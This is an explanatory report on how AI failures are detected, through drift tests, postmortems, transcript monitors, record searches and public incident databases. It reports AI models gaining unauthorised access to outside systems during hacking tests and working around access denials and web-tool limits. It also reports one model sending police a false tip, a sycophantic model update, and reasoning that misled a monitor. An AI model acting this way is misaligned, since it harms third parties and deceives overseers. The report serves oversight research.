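A threshold of 20 is stricter than the airline needs, and 10 would shorten the delay by most of a day. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that the delay grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the time between false alarms. It grows faster when the data look more alike before and after the change. A day with an average of 26 failures provides only about a ninth as much evidence of a change as a day with an average of 40, so the same protection against false alarms requires about nine times as much delay.

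No other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same rate of false alarms if the counts are independent and the airline knows both averages. Neither condition is certain in practice. Failures often come in clusters, for example when a server breaks for an hour or one customer retries ten times, and false alarms will then be more common than the table suggests. The number of bookings also changes. If a holiday brings 50% more bookings, the airline should raise k by 50% for that day, or the chart may signal a problem when only bookings have grown.

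The normal average is an estimate. Heidema and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 200 observations before starting a chart. Collecting 200 daily counts would take more than six months, and a company may well have replaced its model by then. In their simulations with small counts, charts that ignored the uncertainty in this average had a 40% to 60% chance of giving false alarms more often than intended.

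One method raises the threshold for an alarm by an amount that depends on how little data there is. It was tested on records of chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes, among travellers returning home between 2017 and 2023. A version that also used expert knowledge found nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. The test used past data, but rare AI failures likewise involve small counts and a short history.

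Many alarms in live services are simpler than this. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Microsoft monitor that reports a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. Such a rule is easy to explain to an on-call engineer, but it would probably never trigger if the failure rate rose from 1% to 3% and stayed there.

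### Detecting drift in a model's answers

Software can count the errors from failed bookings, but a model that becomes less careful or more flattering may produce no errors. One way to detect this drift is to ask the model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers.

A well-known early example is from 2023, when many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested two of the models behind it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had kept the March and June versions of both, so the researchers could give each version the same questions. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

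The first version of the study got wide attention for finding that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. A model can have an ability and not use it for a particular prompt. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They thought it was equally bad at the task in both months, and only its usual guess had changed.

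The researchers later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. On this version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out composites with small factors, the researchers drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those composites are even or end in 5. Someone who called these numbers composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%. The revised result can't rule out that GPT-4 used this shortcut in March, so the drop may not be a real loss of ability.

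The coding results had a similar problem. The researchers used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and asked for the code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the site's tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, June's score rose to 70%, while March's stayed at 52%. GPT-4 had become better at writing code but worse at following the instruction to give only the code.

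Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour matters even if ability stays the same. A company that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have seen most of it fail in June. For a monitor, confusing behaviour with capability is a problem mainly when someone has to choose a repair. This company needed a line of code to strip out the formatting, and a better model would not have helped.

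In the study's prime-number test, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. A chart of answer length would have revealed the change at once, even to someone who didn't know which numbers were prime. Length is also easy to log and needs no grader, whereas an AI model that grades answers makes errors of its own.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The update corrected some old mistakes and introduced new ones. A hospital that had checked the model's answers on certain topics in March would have needed to check them again.

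A model's answers can differ randomly between runs, so a drift test needs to run the same version twice to measure that variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions and found that 27% of its answers changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change between March and June was real drift.

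### Problems that people noticed first

OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern OpenAI calls sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

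OpenAI found the problem within about three days of the first release. Before the release, its automated tests had generally looked good, and so had an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users in the trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

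The A/B test was also weak evidence on this point because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had used as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this reward probably made the model more agreeable. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce more flattery, and a test based on their approval will show an improvement.

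OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers, and it promised to block releases over concerns like theirs even when the metrics look good. This is reasonable after a failure. Readers could better judge how much weight to give the testers if OpenAI had also reported how often testers feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out to be fine.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. The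 other two faults appeared on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but the company didn't immediately connect the jump to the change. It corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began.

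Anthropic says its tests missed the faults partly because the tests were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault would also have been hard to detect from an overall score. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of test questions, and the fault cuts this to 40% on the affected requests. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls only to 79.7%. The company would have to ask more than 100,000 questions before the change and as many after it to distinguish this drop from chance. When the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls to 73.6%, and about 300 questions before and 300 after would be enough.

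The company could have found the fault with far fewer questions by testing each type of server separately, since the score on the wrong servers would have been 40%. Some users were accidentally better placed to notice the fault, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. These users got many bad answers in a row, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

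Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't easily look at the bad answers. The company said it would build more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live service, and develop better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar trouble caused by three changes to the product in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, accidentally kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and told the model to keep its answers short. It began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using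 a different build from the public one. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one score by 3%. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20 and credited users' reports with making the fixes possible.

Companies chose to publish these cases, and they rarely explain publicly a fault that an automated monitor catches in ten minutes. Chen, Yan and colleagues looked more broadly, studying hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. An "incident" here is a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone.

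| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Monitors' reports that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| People's reports that were false alarms | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The gap may be partly because the services are new. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from other kinds of software. Their monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 elsewhere.

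The type of failure also explains part of the gap. In 14.5% of the serious incidents examined closely, the model ran normally but gave a bad answer. Monitors that watch for errors and delays can't detect these failures, and users often reported them instead. When a monitor does catch an incident, its automated report usually names the failing service and links to repair instructions. Engineers resolved these incidents faster than the ones people reported.

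A monitor might have caught some of the faults counted in the 38.3% an hour later, so the figure is not the share that monitors would have missed altogether. It also excludes faults that nobody noticed. The data come from a single company and end in early 2024, so today's figure could be quite different.

### Reading every run of a coding agent

OpenAI has published the most extensive results from a monitor that reads whole transcripts. The company uses it on the coding agents that its employees work with. These agents can access some of the company's internal systems, including the code behind its safeguards. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to read each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It then labels suspicious cases by category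 and severity and sends them to people for review.

In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and many of these came from red-teaming, in which employees try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming by a model. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' activity.

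A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If the total was 30 million runs, the monitor raised a moderate alert about once every 30,000 runs. The monitor in the earlier example, which had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would have raised 30,000 false alarms on the same runs.

Some of the alerts led to fixes. In one case, an agent met an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar cases became less common but did not stop. The company says it has seen agents that are too eager to finish a task, but no evidence so far that they have goals beyond the task.

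The number of cases the monitor missed is harder to estimate. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the most obvious cases, which are also likely to be the easiest for a monitor to catch. The number of reports matters too. If there were only 20, a monitor that catches 86% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging them all.

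The absence of alerts at the highest level has the same weakness. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, and two had occurred, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing no alert. Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases its monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor got a perfect score in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company says this test was easier than real work in several ways. Later searches of the stored transcripts may find some of the cases the monitor missed.

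## What can be found by searching stored records months later?

A monitor can look only for problems that someone has already thought of. If a company keeps its transcripts, it can search them again when it learns of a new kind of problem. Anthropic did this several times in 2026 and published enough detail to show what such searches can find and how they can fail.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted the first search, which Anthropic began on July 23 to check whether its own models had done anything similar during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic saw signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day.

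Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by July 24 the company had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which reached the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had known about it. On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three organisations but couldn't reach the third. It published its account on July 30.

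In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. The models in these runs also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then greatly widened its search, to about 481 million transcripts. These included training runs, the logs of subagents (agents to which another agent hands part of its work) and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic reported on September 9 that this search had found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

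### Why the incidents went unnoticed

The table shows how long each case went unnoticed. It includes the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic disclosed in October.

| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | July 24 | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
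| False police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | Up to 81 days |

The July search took about a day, so almost all of the lag for the first three incidents passed before anyone started looking. Anthropic monitored its employees' coding agents more closely than its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. A 5% sample, for example, would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

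The July search would have taken too long to do by hand. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 12 years to read 141,006 transcripts. Ten minutes is also not long for reviewing a long run, and some of the runs in these incidents lasted 34 hours.

Nobody outside Anthropic reported the access either, and the two organisations that the company reached had not noticed it. By contrast, users noticed the flattering GPT-4o update within days because they were reading the model's answers. The people affected by an agent's actions may not know that the agent exists, so a company can't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of incident.

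The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that never searches its old records therefore has less to report than one that does. The headline is misleading on one point, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the scan.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a problem in its own tests because its security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in 10 of them an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI published a first report on August 4.

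A network log can reveal outside access even if nobody reads the transcript. In a supposedly sealed test, checking the log also avoids most of the false alarms common in monitoring for rare events, because there is normally no outside traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly. AISI's case was harder because it had deliberately given the agents internet access, so someone had to distinguish unusual traffic from the ordinary kind.

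The two reviews also produced very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with that model, or 21%. Anthropic's July search found 6 runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500. AISI's runs all came from a single challenge with open internet access, whereas Anthropic's came from many tests and several models. Neither figure measures the rate of harm in ordinary use, where people rarely ask a model to break into anything and the released models have safeguards that were switched off for these tests.

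### Searching in two stages

Having a model read 481 million transcripts carefully would cost about $24 million, assuming five cents each. Anthropic therefore used a cheap first stage to select transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then read carefully. At the same assumed price, the second stage would cost $460,000.

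It makes sense to set the first stage more loosely than the second, because the second can remove a false alarm but can't recover a transcript that the first has dropped. Most of what the first stage passes on will then be harmless. For instance, many transcripts contain a web address only because the model was reading documentation.

A case has to pass both stages to be found, so their recalls multiply. If the first stage keeps 95% of the true cases and the second identifies 80% of those, the whole search finds 76%. This assumes the 80% was measured on cases that had passed the first stage. Improving the second stage, such as with a better model or clearer instructions, cannot raise the total above 95%.

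The July search failed at an even earlier step, the choice of which transcripts to look at. Anthropic used what it called an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, partly because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the results quickly. The agent overlooked the whole set of runs that contained the January incident, so a model that was better at reading transcripts would not have found it either. A complete list of test environments, with the number of runs in each, might have exposed the gap at once.

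The September search found all four known incidents again, so it evidently worked for cases like those, but this is limited evidence of high recall. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four were also similar, since they all came from hacking tests that the same partner had built, and Anthropic knew about them when it ran the search. An incident in another setting, with few web addresses in its log, could be harder to find.

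### How a second reading changed the explanation

Stored transcripts also let investigators reconsider the cause of a known incident. In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they often described the real internet as a simulation.

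By September, Anthropic had come to think that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It still thought that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

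Some of the new evidence came from restarting a model at a chosen point in an old transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it mistook real systems for simulated ones, stronger signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Anthropic found that such signs made little difference to its actions until they were unambiguous.

Restarts also weakened tentative evidence that newer models behave better. In July, Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after realising that its target was real, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. When it later restarted that model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5% of the time. A transcript of one run may not show what a model usually does.

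Anthropic tested one of the monitors it uses to review stored records on the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's misleading reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning every time would not solve the problem, because the monitor would probably have missed another of the incidents if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could search its records twice, with the reasoning and without it, and investigate what either search flags. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, but each search might catch cases the other misses.

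### The false police tip and less severe cases

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged that these cases had minimal effect on the world and were much less severe than those it reported in July and September.

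One of them was the false tip about an unsolved murder. Claude's instructions for that run prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not prohibit filling in and sending other forms. A monitor that checked only for violations of these rules could have passed the run.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after hearing from Anthropic. The site had never forwarded it to them. The spam label limited the harm, but it also meant no investigator read the tip and wondered where it had come from.

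The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Slow detection and slow reporting have different remedies, and the 81-day total doesn't show how much of the delay each caused. Public dates for the first three incidents show that Anthropic took months to find them and three days to start telling the affected organisations.

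The tip happened before Anthropic published the results of its largest search, but the two announcements don't contradict each other. In September the company had ruled out only further cases of "similar or worse severity", and it considered the tip less severe. Anthropic had also reported on August 31 that a search of recent internal tests found that models had made use of several misconfigured test environments, without compromising any outside system. A record that accepts near misses would include those cases.

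### METR's investigation

By September 9, METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the public account of these incidents still comes mainly from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

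METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) is a separate document that is easy to mistake for those findings. It assesses part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August and is based only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

Anthropic found the January incident while preparing files for METR, before the investigation began. Someone who has to hand over a complete set of records must first work out what it should contain. Other outside reviews have had narrower material. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, received about 1,300 agent transcripts from OpenAI for its study of the Hugging Face incident, mostly covering July 7 to 13. It could examine that week closely but could not have found a similar incident from January in those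 files.

Outside investigators also need to check that the records are genuine. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the same incident, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### What it means to find nothing

Companies and evaluators sometimes report that they searched their records and found no incidents. METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that, after an initial scan of its own evaluations, it had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. How reassuring such a result is depends on how many runs the search covered, how those runs were chosen, and how many real incidents the search would have caught.

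Under simple conditions, there is a formula for this. Suppose that a company searches n runs, chosen at random and independent of one another. A share p of all runs is harmful, and the search has recall r. The chance that any one run is harmful and the search catches it is p × r, so the chance of finding nothing in n runs is:

(1 - p × r)^n ≈ e^(-n × p × r)

This chance falls to 5% when n × p × r equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is therefore:

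p = 3 / (n × r)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, a search like this would find nothing less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be much lower than the limit, or zero, so the limit isn't an estimate of it. False alarms don't affect the calculation as long as people check and correctly dismiss all of them.

Suppose the airline searches 50,000 random runs of its booking agent for cases where the agent exposed one customer's data to another, and finds none. If the search has a recall of 60%, the upper limit on the rate of exposures is 3 / (50,000 × 0.6), or one run in 10,000. An agent that handles a million runs a month could still be exposing data about 100 times a month.

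| Recall of the search | Upper limit on the harm rate | Most cases per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 16,667 | 60 |
| 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,667 | 600 |

The airline can't tell which row applies unless it knows the recall. Searching more runs lowers the limit but doesn't show what the recall is, and a search that can't detect the problem will find nothing however many runs it covers.

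A limit on the rate of incidents like the four Anthropic already knew about should count only transcripts in which the model could have reached an outside organisation, which requires internet access. Most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. If only the 9.2 million that passed the first stage count, the formula gives a limit of about one in 3 million, assuming perfect recall. Counting all 481 million would lower the limit to about one in 160 million.

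The transcripts were also not independent, because a misconfigured test environment can affect every run that uses it, as happened when four runs of one test reached the same organisation. If the 9.2 million transcripts came from 5,000 environments, and a fault usually affected all the runs in an environment or none of them, the search would be closer to 5,000 independent checks than to 9.2 million. Even with perfect recall, the limit would then be about one environment in 1,700.

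Anthropic chose the transcripts to find a particular kind of incident, and took many of them from tests and training, rather than sampling at random from everything Claude does. This is a sensible way to find cases, since a random sample of ordinary conversations would probably have contained none. But the result can't be applied to customers' use of Claude, or to harms that leave no web address in the log. Recall for those harms may be close to zero, in which case the formula gives no useful limit.

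Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage dropped would hardly help a company check its search for very rare events. Anthropic's first stage dropped about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of them perfectly and found nothing, the upper limit on the share of missed cases would be one in 1,000, which would still allow about 472,000 missed cases.

Planting known cases is more practical. Staff can write or simulate transcripts of incidents, mix them with real transcripts and count how many the search finds. By the same arithmetic, if the search finds all of 60 independent planted cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/60, so its recall for cases of that kind is probably at least 95%. Someone other than the search's designers should plant the cases, because the designers may plant only what they already know it can find.

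## What do public incident databases capture, and what do they miss?

Companies rarely publish their logs, so outsiders who want to know what harm AI is doing mostly rely on databases built from news reports.

### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors sent in articles they came across rather than searching for incidents, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

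What a database captures also depends on what its editors decide to look into. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of these concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors searched back through Kosovo's local news after seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election there. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence operations. This suggests that a database can miss many incidents in countries whose local news no editor has searched.

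The same batch includes an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which took about five years to reach the database. Delays like this make the most recent years look too low on a chart by event date. A real rise can appear to level off until editors add the missing incidents.

The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles instead of relying on submissions. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that don't seem to involve harm or a risk of it. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article separately, and the majority label becomes the event's label. For example, if the software has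 labelled an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, it changes the label to hazard.

To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether any of them belongs with the new one. But the software collects articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. One entry dated December 2, 2026 is about the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in 2025 over pirated books.

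Like the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors, but its scope is wider. It covers simpler algorithms as well as AI, and controversies as well as harmful events. For example, a public dispute over a city's plan to buy a surveillance system could qualify before the system was in use.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
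|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Automated news collection |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm or plausible future harm |
| Duplicates | Editors group reports under one incident | A model groups similar events, but late coverage often becomes a new entry |
| Latest total | Incident number 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,565 entries on December 2, 2026 |

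The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards. Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that hazards made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries, or 37%. Many of these record a warning rather than an event. Of the nine entries dated December 2, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings, including Elon Musk's about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's to students about deepfakes. Because the total includes warnings, it will rise when people worry more about AI, even if nothing else has changed.

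Excluding hazards helps, but the remaining incidents vary in quality. For example, one story claimed that an AI model had replaced most of a company's programmers. The OECD monitor's software recorded that the story was anonymous and unverified, but still classed it as an incident.

### Sorting incidents with a language model

Finding out which kinds of harm are growing requires sorting incidents into categories. The AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies, or sets of categories, including one for types of harm and another for technical causes (AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's reports under five taxonomies, which cover the severity of the harm, its cause, the system's risk level under the EU AI Act, and the broad and narrow type of risk.

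MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how well models classify incidents. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a label for each. MIT compared the classifications from eight models with these labels.

For ratings on a scale, such as severity, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

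kappa = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here squares the size of each disagreement, so ratings of 1 and 3 count four times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the agreement expected by chance gives 0. The two reviewers reached 0.56 on the EU risk levels but only 0.31 on severity, which means their disagreement about severity was 69% of what chance would produce.

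At first, four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk levels. After MIT clarified its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. It gave the same answer 94% of the time when MIT repeated the test.

This shows that a model can do about as well as a person on these ten incidents, but that is a low standard for severity. MIT also developed the clearer instructions using the same incidents it tested them on, so the result may be too favourable. It compared the models with labels that two people had discussed, which probably contain fewer slips than either person's first attempt. MIT plans a larger test, with some incidents set aside for checking.

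It also plans to reclassify every report with the new model and instructions. Using them only for new reports would make the old and new figures impossible to compare reliably, especially for rare categories. Suppose 2% of incidents truly belong in the EU's "unacceptable" category every year. The old model finds all of them but also wrongly adds 1% of the other incidents, so the recorded share is about 3%. If a new model wrongly adds 3% of the other incidents, the recorded share rises to about 5%, even though the true share is still 2%.

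The OECD faces this problem on a larger scale. In November 2024 it replaced an older machine-learning method with language models, and it has been relabelling its earlier entries to match. Until that work is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 may compare entries labelled by two different methods.

### Trends in the recorded incidents

Both collections are growing. The AI Incident Database assigned 101 new incident numbers between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 148 between May and July 2026, and another 210 by mid-November. The OECD's monitor grew from about 19,027 entries in mid-November to 19,565 on December 2, or roughly 28 a day.

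But the OECD also reports that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". The share can fall even when the number of incidents rises quickly. For example, if AI news events tripled from 100,000 to 300,000 a year while incidents doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the incidents' share would fall from 2% to 1.3%.

The falling share suggests that growing media interest in AI could explain much of the increase. It doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because AI news also includes product launches, investments and share prices, and more coverage of these would lower the share even if AI caused just as many injuries. Comparing incidents with the amount of AI use would be more informative, but usage figures are much harder to find.

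MIT's tracker shows what kinds of incidents people report. The share of reports involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share involving incidents that someone caused intentionally. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. The share that MIT attributes to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen.

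That last finding does not show that AI systems fail less often, because the share of such failures can fall while their number rises. If there were 50 among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 200 in the next, their share would fall from 50% to 30%. A wave of deepfake scams could produce this pattern by adding many incidents of another kind to the total.

Two versions of MIT's findings also differ on which categories have grown as a share of incidents every year since 2022. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists both fraud and false or misleading information, but the other version mentions only fraud. New entries, new labels or an editorial choice could explain the difference. Anyone who quotes one of these trends should record the date and the version of the classifier.

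### What news coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that an incident is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim speaks English and can attract attention. A fatal crash involving a driverless car meets most of these conditions, and a regulator will probably also investigate it.

Their contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own rejected loan. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern. Such a model could harm far more people than the crash and never appear in a database.

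Mengesha and colleagues also tried using the two databases to count the conversations in which an AI system encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support about them. They used a language model to find matching entries for 2024 and 2025, then inspected the results.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
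| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |

Of the other six entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, three were safety tests and three were composite stories, which describe a pattern across many people rather than one event. One composite story was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That entry and another composite raised the model's estimate of the harm recorded for 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, compared with 2 for 2024.

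Most of the OECD's 77 entries were repeated coverage of the same cases and lawsuits, or composite stories. Entries rose almost tenfold from the first year to the second, but distinct cases rose only from one to three. If the true rate had not changed, at least three of the four cases would still fall in the second year about 31% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues built a tool that should, by its own rule, report no trend when either year being compared has fewer than three matches. The AI Incident Database had only two matches for 2024. They still describe the counts as consistent in direction with their main estimate, which they made from other data. The direction does match, but counts this small add very little support.

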